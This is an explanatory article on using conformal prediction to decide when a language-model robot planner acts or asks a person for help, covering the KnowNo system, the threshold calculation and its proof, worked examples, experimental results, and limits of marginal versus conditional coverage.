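# Conformal prediction for language-model and robot planners that ask for help

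## How a planner's confidence becomes a decision to act or ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of plausible answers. The user picks a success rate, such as 90 percent, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the correct answer at least that often. It works with any model, even a bad one, provided the user has labelled examples that resemble the cases to come. Robotics researchers use it to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should act on its own and when it should ask a person for help. The robot acts if the set contains only one plausible action and asks if it contains more.

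According to the historical notes in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, and Glenn Shafer coined the name in 2003 while writing a book on it with them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought it to language-model planning with a system called KnowNo.

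### The language model as planner

Using a language model as a planner means describing the robot's situation in words. In Ren and colleagues' set-up, the model receives a description of the objects the robot has detected, the person's instruction and a few examples of sensible plans from other scenes. It replies with a next step, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and a separate low-level controller turns that step into movement.

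The division of labour has lasted, though many planners now take in images as well as text. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a launch post from July 2026, describes a "high-level brain" that plans multi-step tasks and hands the motor work to a lower-level model. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose model direct a humanoid through an unfamiliar kitchen by calling ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Such planners still make mistakes. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in scenarios designed to bring out failures, and the models often misunderstood their surroundings.

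To decide whether to ask, the robot needs a number for how strongly the planner favours each possible step. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives a score for the whole sentence. This score depends heavily on the number of tokens, so a wordy plan can score below a terse one just because it is longer.

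Ren and colleagues avoid this problem with a multiple-choice question. The model first writes four different options. A program labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". The model must then answer with a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's confidence score. Every answer is one token long, so differences in length no longer affect the scores.

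In their running example, a robot hears "place the bowl in the microwave" while two bowls stand on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The person means the plastic one. Suppose the planner gives the metal bowl a confidence of 0.55, the plastic bowl 0.38, and the other options a total of 0.07 (figures invented for illustration).

### Why confidence is not the chance of being right

The 0.55 can be read as a 55 percent chance that the metal bowl is correct only if the model is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that among the predictions a model makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong.

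Assistant models are usually not well calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match their accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the probability that models gave each answer letter on four-option exam questions, which is the same kind of signal a multiple-choice planner supplies. They compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

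Tuning made the models more accurate but much worse calibrated. With tuning and the usual chat format, Qwen3 4B rose from 67.7 to 73.0 percent correct, while its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Gemma 3 4B's error rose from 0.06 to 0.42, and the average increase across the six models was 0.16. The same models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. A planner that rates options it has just written may share this bias, depending on how its prompt presents them.

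These are fairly small models answering exam questions, but stronger models seem no better calibrated on longer work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents review finished work on 100 programming tasks and state the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave 73 percent on average against a true success rate of 35 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 77 against 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 61 against 27. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77 percent but succeeded in 31 percent of them. Stated confidence is a different signal from the probability a model assigns to an answer letter, and a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model releases, so a roboticist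 can't look them up there.

Subtracting a constant from a model's confidence scores would not calibrate them, because the error varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 models and finds the greatest overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a higher success rate on simple errands than on difficult ones.

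*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before they are used as probabilities. Even the ranking can be weak. When Kaddour and colleagues' agents reviewed finished work, they gave a successful task a higher estimate than a failed one with a probability between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

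A simple rule with a fixed cutoff is to act whenever the top option scores above 0.5 and otherwise ask. Under this rule, the robot in the kitchen heats the metal bowl. The cutoff alone doesn't tell us how often the robot will go wrong over a year of errands, because the error rate also depends on the model and the mix of tasks. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), a paper on robots that navigate by spoken-style instructions, makes the point that a cutoff on a model's top probability has no distribution-free interpretation (one that is valid whatever process generates the tasks) unless a calibration argument supplies one.

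A more sophisticated rule that still uses the uncorrected scores does little better. Ren and colleagues tried ranking the options by confidence and adding them to the set until their total passed 1 − ε, where ε is the error level, the share of missed labels the user accepts. If the scores were true probabilities, sets built with ε = 0.25 would miss at most a quarter of correct labels. In tests with a robot arm sorting toy food, that setting made the robot ask for help at 87 percent of steps. The researchers had to raise ε to 0.42 for the rule to match the planning error rate that conformal prediction reached at ε = 0.25. The uncorrected scores made this robot too cautious, but with another model or another set of tasks they could just as easily make it too ready to act without asking.

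### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction leaves the scores unchanged and computes the cutoff from data. The commonly used version is called split conformal prediction because it sets the cutoff using examples kept separate from the model's training data.

1. Collect N example tasks of the kind the robot will face. The planner lists and scores its options for each, and a person marks one option as the correct label. This is the calibration set. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks, and labelling them took about an hour and a half when each task had a single step.
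2. For each task compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the confidence the planner gave to the correct label. If the planner gave the correct option 0.9, the score is 0.1. If it gave the correct option 0.07, the score is 0.93. High scores mark the tasks on which the planner was badly wrong.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest. Choose an error level ε, compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and take the k-th smallest score. Call it q.
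4. When a new task arrives, put into the prediction set every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. This is the threshold.
5. If the prediction set is a singleton, meaning that it holds exactly one option, carry that option out. If it holds more, show the person the options and ask.

Only the first three steps need labels, and the robot does them once, before deployment. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same recipe, with the same formula for q, to a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed actions before the robot takes them.

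The calibration data must be separate from the training data because a model tends to fit the examples it has learned from. Scores on those familiar examples are too low, which makes q too low and the prediction sets too small to reach the promised coverage, meaning the probability that a set contains the correct label (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The original "full" version of the method avoids the split by refitting the model once for every possible answer to every new case, which is hardly practical with a large language model.

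"Calibration" has a narrower meaning here than in the studies of overconfidence. The calibration step finds a threshold but doesn't change the planner's confidence scores, so a score of 0.55 is no closer to a 55 percent chance of being right than it was before.

### Why the set contains the correct label often enough

The proof uses the new task's nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the confidence in its correct label. This score is unknown when the robot plans because nobody has told it which option is correct. By step 4, the correct label is in the prediction set exactly when this score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. So we need to find how often that happens.

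Place the N calibration scores on a line and assume that no two scores are equal. They leave N + 1 gaps into which the new score can fall: below the smallest, between each neighbouring pair, and above the largest. If the new task is just another task of the same kind, each gap is equally likely. Exactly k of the gaps lie below the k-th smallest score, so

P(correct label in the set) = k / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

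The inequality holds because k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Rounding adds less than one to k, so coverage also stays below 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1). With a few hundred calibration tasks, the sets therefore cover the correct label almost exactly as often as the user asked. Ties between scores can only raise coverage.

The "+ 1" counts the new task, and leaving it out breaks the guarantee in small samples. With 20 calibration tasks and ε = 0.10, the plain 90th percentile is the 18th score, which gives coverage of 18/21, or about 86 percent. With the "+ 1", the threshold is the 19th score, which gives 19/21, or just over 90 percent.

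The step "each gap is equally likely" requires the calibration tasks and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have appeared in any order. The new task's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among them, from lowest to highest. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but independence isn't required. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes what can come next. The condition fails if the new task differs systematically from the old ones, as when the calibration tasks came from a tidy kitchen and the robot now works in a cluttered one.

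The argument does not depend on any property of the planner. The planner's scores may be inflated, but the ranking still holds because the inflation affects calibration tasks and new tasks alike. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The prediction sets would then be random collections of labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. Such sets would be valid but useless, while better scores would produce smaller sets.

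### The two bowls, worked by hand

This example uses 19 calibration tasks so that N + 1 is 20. Their nonconformity scores, also invented, are in sorted order 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.49, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71, 0.82 and 0.93. The planner has given the metal bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the plastic bowl 0.38.

At ε = 0.10, k is 20 × 0.90 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.82, so the threshold is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Both bowls pass and no other option can, so the set has two members and the robot asks which bowl the person meant.

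At ε = 0.25, k is 20 × 0.75 = 15. The 15th smallest score is 0.55, so the threshold is 0.45. Only the metal bowl meets the threshold. Because the prediction set contains one option, the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking for help.

| Error level ε | Rank k | Score q | Threshold 1 − q | Prediction set | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 | none | none | every option | asks |
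| 0.10 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.18 | metal, plastic | asks |
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.37 | metal, plastic | asks |
| 0.25 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | metal | heats the metal bowl |
| 0.35 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.58 | empty | depends on the rule |

Both worked settings satisfy their guarantee. At ε = 0.25, the user has accepted sets that miss the correct label in up to a quarter of tasks, averaged over possible tasks and calibration sets, and this task is one of the misses. The set contains only one label, which is incorrect (a wrong singleton), so the robot acts on it without asking. A stricter error level makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out. If the planner had given the metal bowl a confidence of 0.85 and the plastic bowl 0.10, the robot would have heated the metal bowl at ε = 0.10 as well.

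The first and last rows of the table show the extremes. With 19 tasks, any ε below 0.05 requires a 20th score, which does not exist. By convention, q is then infinite, so the set includes every option and the robot always asks. At ε = 0.35, even the top option's confidence is below the threshold, so the set is empty. Ren and colleagues' robot asks for help unless the set contains exactly one option, so it also asks when the set is empty. Feliren and colleagues fill an empty set with the planner's top choice, and under that rule the robot would heat the metal bowl.

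## From covering the correct option to completing the task

Coverage concerns whether a set of options includes the correct one, but the user wants the robot to complete the task, such as putting the right bowl in the microwave. KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues built, adds a person who chooses from the set and a controller that carries out the choice. Under certain conditions, the guarantee about the set then extends to the task.

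### What KnowNo does with an instruction

KnowNo combines the multiple-choice scoring and the calibrated threshold from the previous section. The planner writes four options, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the options whose scores meet the threshold make up the prediction set. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the program also shuffles the five options before the model scores them, because a model may score certain letters higher regardless of the text beside them.

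If the set contains more than one option, a language model can turn them into an ordinary question, such as which of the two bowls the person wants. A vague instruction doesn't always lead to a question. In an example from the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, an apple and a dirty sponge lie on the counter, and the person says that "it" is rotten and should go. The robot doesn't ask, because putting the apple in the compost scores well above every other option.

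When the robot asks for help, the person picks the correct option if it is in the set and halts the robot if it isn't. If the correct option is "an option not listed here" and it is in the set, the person names the missing action.

### The argument, and what it needs

Ren and colleagues prove that a robot following these rules completes at least 1 − ε of new tasks. The basic result is for tasks with a single planning step, though they extend it to longer ones by calibrating on whole sequences. They also tighten the threshold slightly, so that the promise holds for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The proof goes through the possible outcomes of a task:

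- The set contains the correct option and nothing else. The robot carries it out.
- The set contains the correct option along with others. The robot asks, the person picks the correct one, and the robot carries it out.
- The set does not contain the correct option. Either the robot acts on a wrong singleton, or it asks and the person halts it.

The robot fails only when the correct option is missing, and conformal prediction keeps the probability of that at or below ε. Hence

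P(task completed) ≥ 1 − ε.

A robot that heats the metal bowl and a robot that stops and does nothing count equally as failures here. At ε = 0.15, the user knows that at most 15 percent of tasks will fail, but not how many of those failures will be wrong actions rather than halts.

The argument has five premises:

1. The option marked correct in each calibration task is the one the person really wants.
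2. New tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks.
3. The text given to the planner describes the scene accurately.
4. The person, when asked, picks the correct option if it is there.
5. The controller can carry out the chosen action.

**Correct labels.** The experiments satisfy this premise because a script first draws a goal, such as putting the Coke in the top drawer, and then a vaguer instruction that fits it, such as "Put the Coke in the drawer", so the researchers know the correct option before the planner sees anything. For a robot in a home, Ren and colleagues imagine the user stating his or her true intentions while the robot collects calibration data. If someone else labels the data and guesses wrong about what the household wants, the sets will still contain the labeller's choice as often as promised. But how often they contain the user's choice is unknown, and the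 difference can't be detected from the calibration data. Ren and colleagues do not list this as a limitation.

Even with correct labels, a planner can cover a task without detecting the ambiguity in the instruction. In one of the kitchen scenarios, a Sprite and a Coke stand on the counter, there are two drawers, and the instruction is to put the soda in the drawer, which has four possible readings. The prediction set contained only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it", which happened to be what the person meant, so the task counted as a success without the planner asking a question. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the same set would have contained only a wrong option.

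If new tasks differ from the calibration tasks, coverage can drop below 1 − ε, and the rest of the argument no longer follows. In the experiments, the same script generates both sets of tasks, so they are similar by design. The paper states this similarity as an assumption but doesn't list it among the limitations.

Completing the task also requires an accurate description of the scene. If the object detector misses the plastic bowl, the planner may offer only the metal one, and the robot may act on it without asking for help. Ren and colleagues name this assumption, together with the assumption that the robot can carry out its actions, as the primary limitation of their work. In one of their experiments, which used toy food, the detector often confused dark-coloured items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they kept such items from appearing together.

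The assumption of accurate perception could be relaxed by calibrating on texts from the same fallible detector the robot uses, labelled by people looking at the real scene. The detector's mistakes would then show up as low scores for correct options, so the threshold would fall to compensate and the robot would ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues leave including perception errors in the calibration to future work.

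Even when the robot's set of options includes the correct one, the task can fail if the person asked for help gives a wrong answer. The conference version of the KnowNo paper mentions possible human error only in its discussion of related work, while the longer version posted online lists the assumption of faithful help as a limitation. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) also points out this assumption, and adds that KnowNo therefore does nothing to make its questions easy to answer.

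Completing the task also requires a capable controller. The gripper may slip or the drawer may jam, and the planner's confidence scores carry little information about such events. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings and cannot be measured by inspecting the model.

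If the last three premises can fail, the failures at worst add up:

P(task completed) ≥ 1 − ε − P(wrong description) − P(wrong answer) − P(failed execution).

A wrong answer here means that the robot asks for help and the person picks the wrong option. The formula gives a simple upper limit on the probability that the task fails, assuming coverage still holds. Conformal prediction controls only ε. The other terms have to be measured on the detector, the person and the controller, and the 2023 experiments include only the controller measurement.

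*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* calls it unrealistic to assume that the controller can always execute the plan, and removes the assumption by changing what the options describe. The robot samples ten possible motions from its controller, and a learned model predicts the outcome of each. The options are short descriptions of these outcomes, plus "none of the above". If "none of the above" is the only member of the prediction set, the robot asks a person to correct its movements by hand. When given clear instructions to put a cup in one of two bins, the robot reached its 85 percent target over 20 trials. The guarantee now requires descriptions that match what the motions really do, rather than a controller that can always execute the plan.

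### Blocks and bowls in simulation

The first experiments took place in a physics simulator. A robot arm faces three blocks and three bowls in different colours and has to move some of them to a given place. The planner was PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous in three ways and treated each as a separate experiment with its own distribution of tasks:

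- Attribute: the instruction uses a loose name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl.
- Numeric: it gives a vague quantity, such as "a few blocks".
- Spatial: it says "next to" when the person has a particular side in mind.

Each KnowNo experiment had a target success rate of 85 percent and ran 200 trials per method. Overall, KnowNo's success rate was closer to the target than any alternative's. With 200 trials, chance alone moves a measured rate of 85 percent by about 2.5 points in either direction, and sometimes by 5, so the experiments could detect large departures from the target but not small ones.

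The alternatives were reasonable. "Simple Set" is the previous section's rule of adding up uncorrected scores until they pass 1 − ε. "Ensemble Set" uses the same rule but gets its scores by asking the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counting the answers. "Prompt Set" has the model write out the set of plausible options itself, and "Binary" asks it whether it is certain. The last two have no error level to adjust, so the user can't choose a success rate. On the spatial tasks, Prompt Set succeeded only 35 percent of the time.

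Ren and colleagues then varied ε to compare how much help each method needed for a given success rate. KnowNo needed less than Simple Set, and the difference grew as the instructions became more ambiguous, reaching 24 percent at some success levels. The other comparisons were closer, since Binary did well at certain success rates and Ensemble Set reached high success with little help at the looser error levels. But Ensemble Set needs 20 times the computation, and on some tasks none of its 20 runs chose the correct option. The correct option then scored zero, and asking for more help no longer improved the results.

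Ren and colleagues also used the simulation to test the multiple-choice format. They kept the conformal step and the 85 percent target but replaced the letter probabilities with the probability of each option's full sentence. The help rate rose from 0.18 to 0.32 on the attribute tasks, from 0.69 to 0.82 on the spatial tasks, and from 0.79 to 1.00 on the numeric tasks, where the robot asked for help every time. The numeric options also varied most in length, because "a handful of receptacles" can mean two bowls or three and the planner lists each one. Correcting the sentence scores for length did not help, with rates of 0.36, 0.88 and 1.00 on the same three task types. Length therefore did not fully explain the higher help rates, and the researchers suggest that the model's confidence is also more accurate when it answers a multiple-choice question.

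A smaller experiment used two real robot arms, each able to reach only one side of a table. Every instruction was ambiguous. For example, a person might ask for the mango without saying which side they were standing on. At a target of 85 percent, the plan was right 84 percent of the time and the robot asked for help 92 percent of the time. In ten physical trials, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times. The method can avoid very few questions when nearly every instruction requires one.

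### The office kitchen

The most realistic single-step test used a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen with drawers, waste bins, a microwave and a portable stove. Instructions ranged from "Bring me a Coke" to requests with a vague pronoun, like the one about the rotten apple, and potentially unsafe ones, like the one about the bowl. Some instructions had several acceptable answers, and the prediction set only had to contain at least one of them. For example, if the person wanted a cola, either Coke or Pepsi would do.

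The target was again 85 percent. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues first searched in simulation for the setting at which Simple Set matched KnowNo's planning success, and found ε = 0.24. The table also includes a robot that always acts on its top option and two other language models, which the researchers tested without the physical robot. PaLM 2-L-IF is PaLM 2-L with extra training in following instructions.

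| Method | Language model | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| No help | PaLM 2-L | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L-IF | 0.86 | not tested | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | not tested | 2.50 | 0.86 |

At equal planning success, KnowNo asked for help on 67 percent of tasks and Simple Set on 81 percent. Simple Set's user would also have needed labelled tasks to find that 0.24 was the right setting, and might as well have used those tasks to calibrate properly.

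The planner's top choice was acceptable in 62 percent of tasks. Asking for help raised planning success to 87 percent, but KnowNo asked on 67 percent of tasks. A robot that knew which of its top choices were wrong could have reached 85 percent by asking on 23 percent. Some of KnowNo's extra questions were surely warranted, since a top choice can be right by luck, as with the soda. Still, the gap between 23 and 67 percent is a rough measure of how far the confidence scores were from ideal.

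The premise about the controller did not hold in practice. Ren and colleagues report that the low-level controller succeeded about 86 percent of the time and that task success was 76 percent, short of the 85 percent target. This shortfall is consistent with the inequality above, which guarantees only 71 percent task success when ε = 0.15 and execution fails 14 percent of the time. The 85 percent figure for this robot refers to choosing the right action. For harder jobs, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers also made execution easier by scripting the robot's movements and assuming that the objects' locations were known.

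### What the weaker model shows

When answering multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B, whatever the options said. Its plan success was still 0.87, the same as PaLM 2-L's, but the bias raised its help rate to 0.86, compared with 0.67 for PaLM 2-L.

A biased model often gives the correct option a low score, including on the calibration tasks. Those low scores push the threshold down, so more options pass it, fewer sets are singletons, and the robot asks for help more often. For example, if a planner cannot distinguish between its five options and always gives each a score of 0.2, every calibration task has a nonconformity score of 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, and every option passes on every task. The robot then always asks for help, and if the premises hold, it also completes every task, because the person makes all the decisions.

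So a success rate near the target is almost no evidence of the planner's quality, because it measures the robot and the person working together. The help rate shows how much of the work the person did. An operator who replaces the planner with a worse one and recalibrates will still see the promised success rate, and may only notice the change when people complain about the extra questions.

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) found the same pattern when they ran KnowNo in *Introspective Planning*. They used 400 calibration tasks, 200 test tasks and a target of 85 percent, and counted a success whenever the prediction set contained what the user intended. On household tasks with added safety hazards, KnowNo's success rate was 84.5 percent with both GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, while the help rate fell from 94 percent with GPT-3.5 to 77.5 percent with GPT-4 Turbo. On the original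 kitchen-style tasks, success was 83 percent with both models, and the stronger model reduced help much less, from 74.5 to 72 percent. All these success rates are slightly below the target, but no further than chance would explain with 200 test tasks.

Ren and colleagues' result about set size does depend on the model. They show that conformal prediction gives the smallest possible average set size for the chosen coverage if the confidence scores are true conditional probabilities (the real chance that each option is correct, given what the planner has been told). They suggest that this may be roughly true of large language models. The evidence on overconfidence in the previous section makes that hard to accept for models tuned as assistants, and it is clearly false for a model with GPT-3.5's letter bias.

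A small average set size is also not quite the same as few questions. Over two tasks, sets of one and three options have the same average size as two sets of two, but the robot asks once in the first case and twice in the second. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work could maximise the number of single-option sets.

KnowNo's original figures date from 2023, and the models behind them have since been replaced. OpenAI told developers who used text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model in these tests, to switch to a successor by January 4, 2024, and Google's newer robot planners run on Gemini. The help rates are therefore a poor guide to how much help a current planner would need, but the proof still applies because it doesn't depend on the model.

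Later systems have kept the multiple-choice format, the calibrated threshold and the rule of acting only when the prediction set contains a single option. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), for example, keeps all three, as well as the halt when the right action is missing from the set, but trains the language model to produce smaller sets.

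## Average coverage and coverage in the case at hand

The promise of 90 percent coverage at ε = 0.10 is an average over the calibration sets that the robot's makers might have drawn and over the tasks that the robot might meet. The user, however, has one robot with one calibration set, and cares about the task in front of it. It helps to separate three guarantees:

- Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets and tasks together. The proof that counts gaps between scores establishes only this one.
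- Calibration-conditional coverage is the share of future tasks on which the set contains the correct label, given the threshold that the makers computed from the one calibration set they drew.
- Conditional coverage is coverage within one kind of task, such as tasks involving a hot stove, or, at its most demanding, in one exact situation.

### The luck of the calibration set

Robot makers usually calibrate once and keep the threshold. If their 400 calibration tasks happen to be easy, the threshold will be too strict, and the robot will leave out the correct option too often for as long as that threshold is in use. Marginal coverage is an average over this robot and others whose makers happened to draw hard tasks. Ren and colleagues point out that getting the marginal probability on each new task would require a fresh calibration set for each one.

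The ranking argument also shows how much coverage can vary from one calibration set to another. For a given calibration set, q is fixed, and coverage is the share of all future tasks whose score is at most q. In other words, coverage is the percentile of q among the scores of all possible tasks. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any planner, so coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its distribution is Beta(k, N + 1 − k), and its mean is k/(N + 1), the marginal coverage.

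Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the result in an equivalent form, using the binomial distribution. The result requires the tasks to be independent draws from one source, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose the scores were cards dealt from a known deck of N + 1 cards. They would be exchangeable, but the first N would determine the last, so coverage given the calibration set would be either 0 or 1.

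The table applies the Beta distribution to a target of 90 percent.

| Calibration tasks N | Rank k | Average coverage | One calibration set in 100 gives coverage below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90% | 70% |
| 100 | 91 | 90% | 82% |
| 400 | 361 | 90% | 86% |
| 1,600 | 1,441 | 90% | 88% |

With 400 calibration tasks, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90 percent, but only one in 100 falls short by more than about 3.7 points. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves this shortfall. Vovk also gives a simpler upper bound on the shortfall, √(ln(1/δ)/2N), which at most a fraction δ of calibration sets exceed. With N = 400 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 7.6 points, about twice the exact figure.

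Ren and colleagues tighten KnowNo's threshold so that coverage meets the target for 99 percent of calibration sets. With 400 tasks and a target of 85 percent, that means calibrating at about 89 percent and taking the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. The robot asks more questions as a result. A small calibration set can't support this guarantee. For 90 percent coverage with 99 percent confidence, at least 44 tasks are needed. With fewer, even the largest calibration score may be too low, so the robot would have to ask every time.

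### Fifty hazardous tasks in a thousand

Collecting more calibration tasks reduces the variation in coverage that comes from which tasks happened to be sampled, but coverage can still be very uneven across kinds of task. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 tasks, 50 of which are hazardous, meaning that a wrong action could start a fire or hurt someone. Its prediction sets miss the correct option on all 50 hazardous tasks and contain it on 900 of the other 950. Overall coverage is 90 percent, as the user requested, but it is 94.7 percent on the ordinary tasks and zero on the hazardous ones.

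The calibration step would not prevent this. Of 400 calibration tasks, about 20 would be hazardous. At ε = 0.10, the threshold is the 361st-lowest score, which leaves 39 scores above it, and all the hazardous tasks could be among those 39. This would happen if the planner strongly favoured a familiar action in tasks where that action is dangerous, as with the metal bowl. Some of the misses might end in a halt rather than a wrong action.

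Statisticians have long worried, in other fields, that an average error rate can be wrong for particular groups. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10 percent of men and no women, so both groups could object to being told that the probability of error is 5 percent. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

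### Why no method covers every situation

No method can usefully guarantee 90 percent coverage in every situation separately without assumptions about where the tasks come from. Vovk showed this by adapting a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. His result applies when no exact situation has a positive probability of occurring, as with continuous measurements. Any method that guarantees conditional coverage must then include each possible option with a probability of at least 1 − ε in almost every situation. With five options and ε = 0.10, the set would hold at least 4.5 options on average.

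Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that can be illustrated with the two bowls and any option, such as putting the sponge in the microwave. The proof compares the real world with a second one that is identical except that one task in a billion is exactly this situation, with the sponge as the correct answer. Without assumptions, a guarantee for each situation has to hold in the second world too, so the method must include the sponge in this situation at least 90 percent of the time. But 400 calibration tasks from the second world would almost certainly look just like 400 from the real one. The method therefore has to include the sponge about 90 percent of the time in the real world as well, and the same argument applies to every other option.

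A trivial method can guarantee 90 percent coverage in every case by ignoring the data and returning, at random, every option 90 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise. A robot using this method under KnowNo's rules would ask a person about every task.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a planner that reads text, because there are only finitely many descriptions of a given length and each could recur. For such a planner, a separate threshold for each description guarantees conditional coverage. But at ε = 0.10 the makers would need at least nine calibration tasks with exactly the same description, and with fewer, the set would include every option. In a real home, few instructions are given nine times with nearly the same objects on the counter, so the obstacle remains in practice.

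One option is to assume something about the tasks, such as that similar situations have similar answers. Conditional coverage can then improve as data accumulate, but the guarantee depends on the assumption being true. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a recent method of this kind, which achieves approximate coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution. The other option is to accept a weaker guarantee than coverage in every situation.

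Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 1 − ε coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all tasks. Ordinary conformal prediction can achieve this if the user replaces ε with ε × δ. In the example, hazardous tasks are 5 percent of the total, so the user would set the error rate to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, which means 99.5 percent coverage overall. That allows five misses in 1,000 tasks on average, and even if all five fell on hazardous tasks, they would affect only a tenth of the 50 hazardous tasks. But with 400 calibration tasks, the threshold would come from the second-highest score, and the robot would probably ask about almost everything.

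Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical predictions from continuous data, hardly any improvement on this crude fix is possible. Any method with the same guarantee produces intervals about as wide, on average, as the crude fix would give under good conditions. This is because the guarantee must hold for every group. If no situation occurs twice, a group can be defined by listing any situations, including those whose correct answers are the most surprising, so a method that covers every group must cover surprising answers everywhere.

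### A separate threshold for each group

The demand can be met if the user names a limited number of groups. The makers sort the calibration tasks into these groups, compute a threshold for each, and program the robot to use the threshold for each new task's group. The ranking argument then holds within each group. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter whose canvases are divided into rectangles.

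With separate thresholds for hazardous and ordinary tasks, the prediction sets would cover about 45 of the 50 hazardous tasks and 855 of the 950 ordinary ones, still 900 in total. The robot would ask more questions about hazardous tasks, where the planner's scores are poor, and probably fewer about the rest. The user can also choose different error levels, such as 2 percent for hazardous tasks and 10 percent for others. Vovk suggests the same for spam filters, because discarding a real email does more harm than letting spam through.

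Calibrating each group separately takes more data, because each group needs enough calibration tasks of its own. To get a usable threshold, a group needs at least nine tasks at ε = 0.10 and at least 49 at ε = 0.02. The 20 hazardous tasks in a calibration set of 400 are enough for 90 percent coverage on average, but one in 100 sets of 20 hazardous tasks would give less than about 71 percent. To make the hazardous group's coverage as reliable as 400 tasks would allow, the makers would need 400 hazardous tasks, which means about 8,000 tasks in total if they sample at random. Labelling all 8,000 would take about 30 hours at the pace Ren and colleagues reported for single-step tasks. The makers could instead stage hazardous tasks, since each group only has to resemble future tasks of its own kind, but the staged hazards must resemble the ones that occur in real homes.

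Groups can be very narrow. For example, BOKBO, a gate for robot actions, sets a separate threshold for each task. But each further split leaves fewer calibration tasks in each group.

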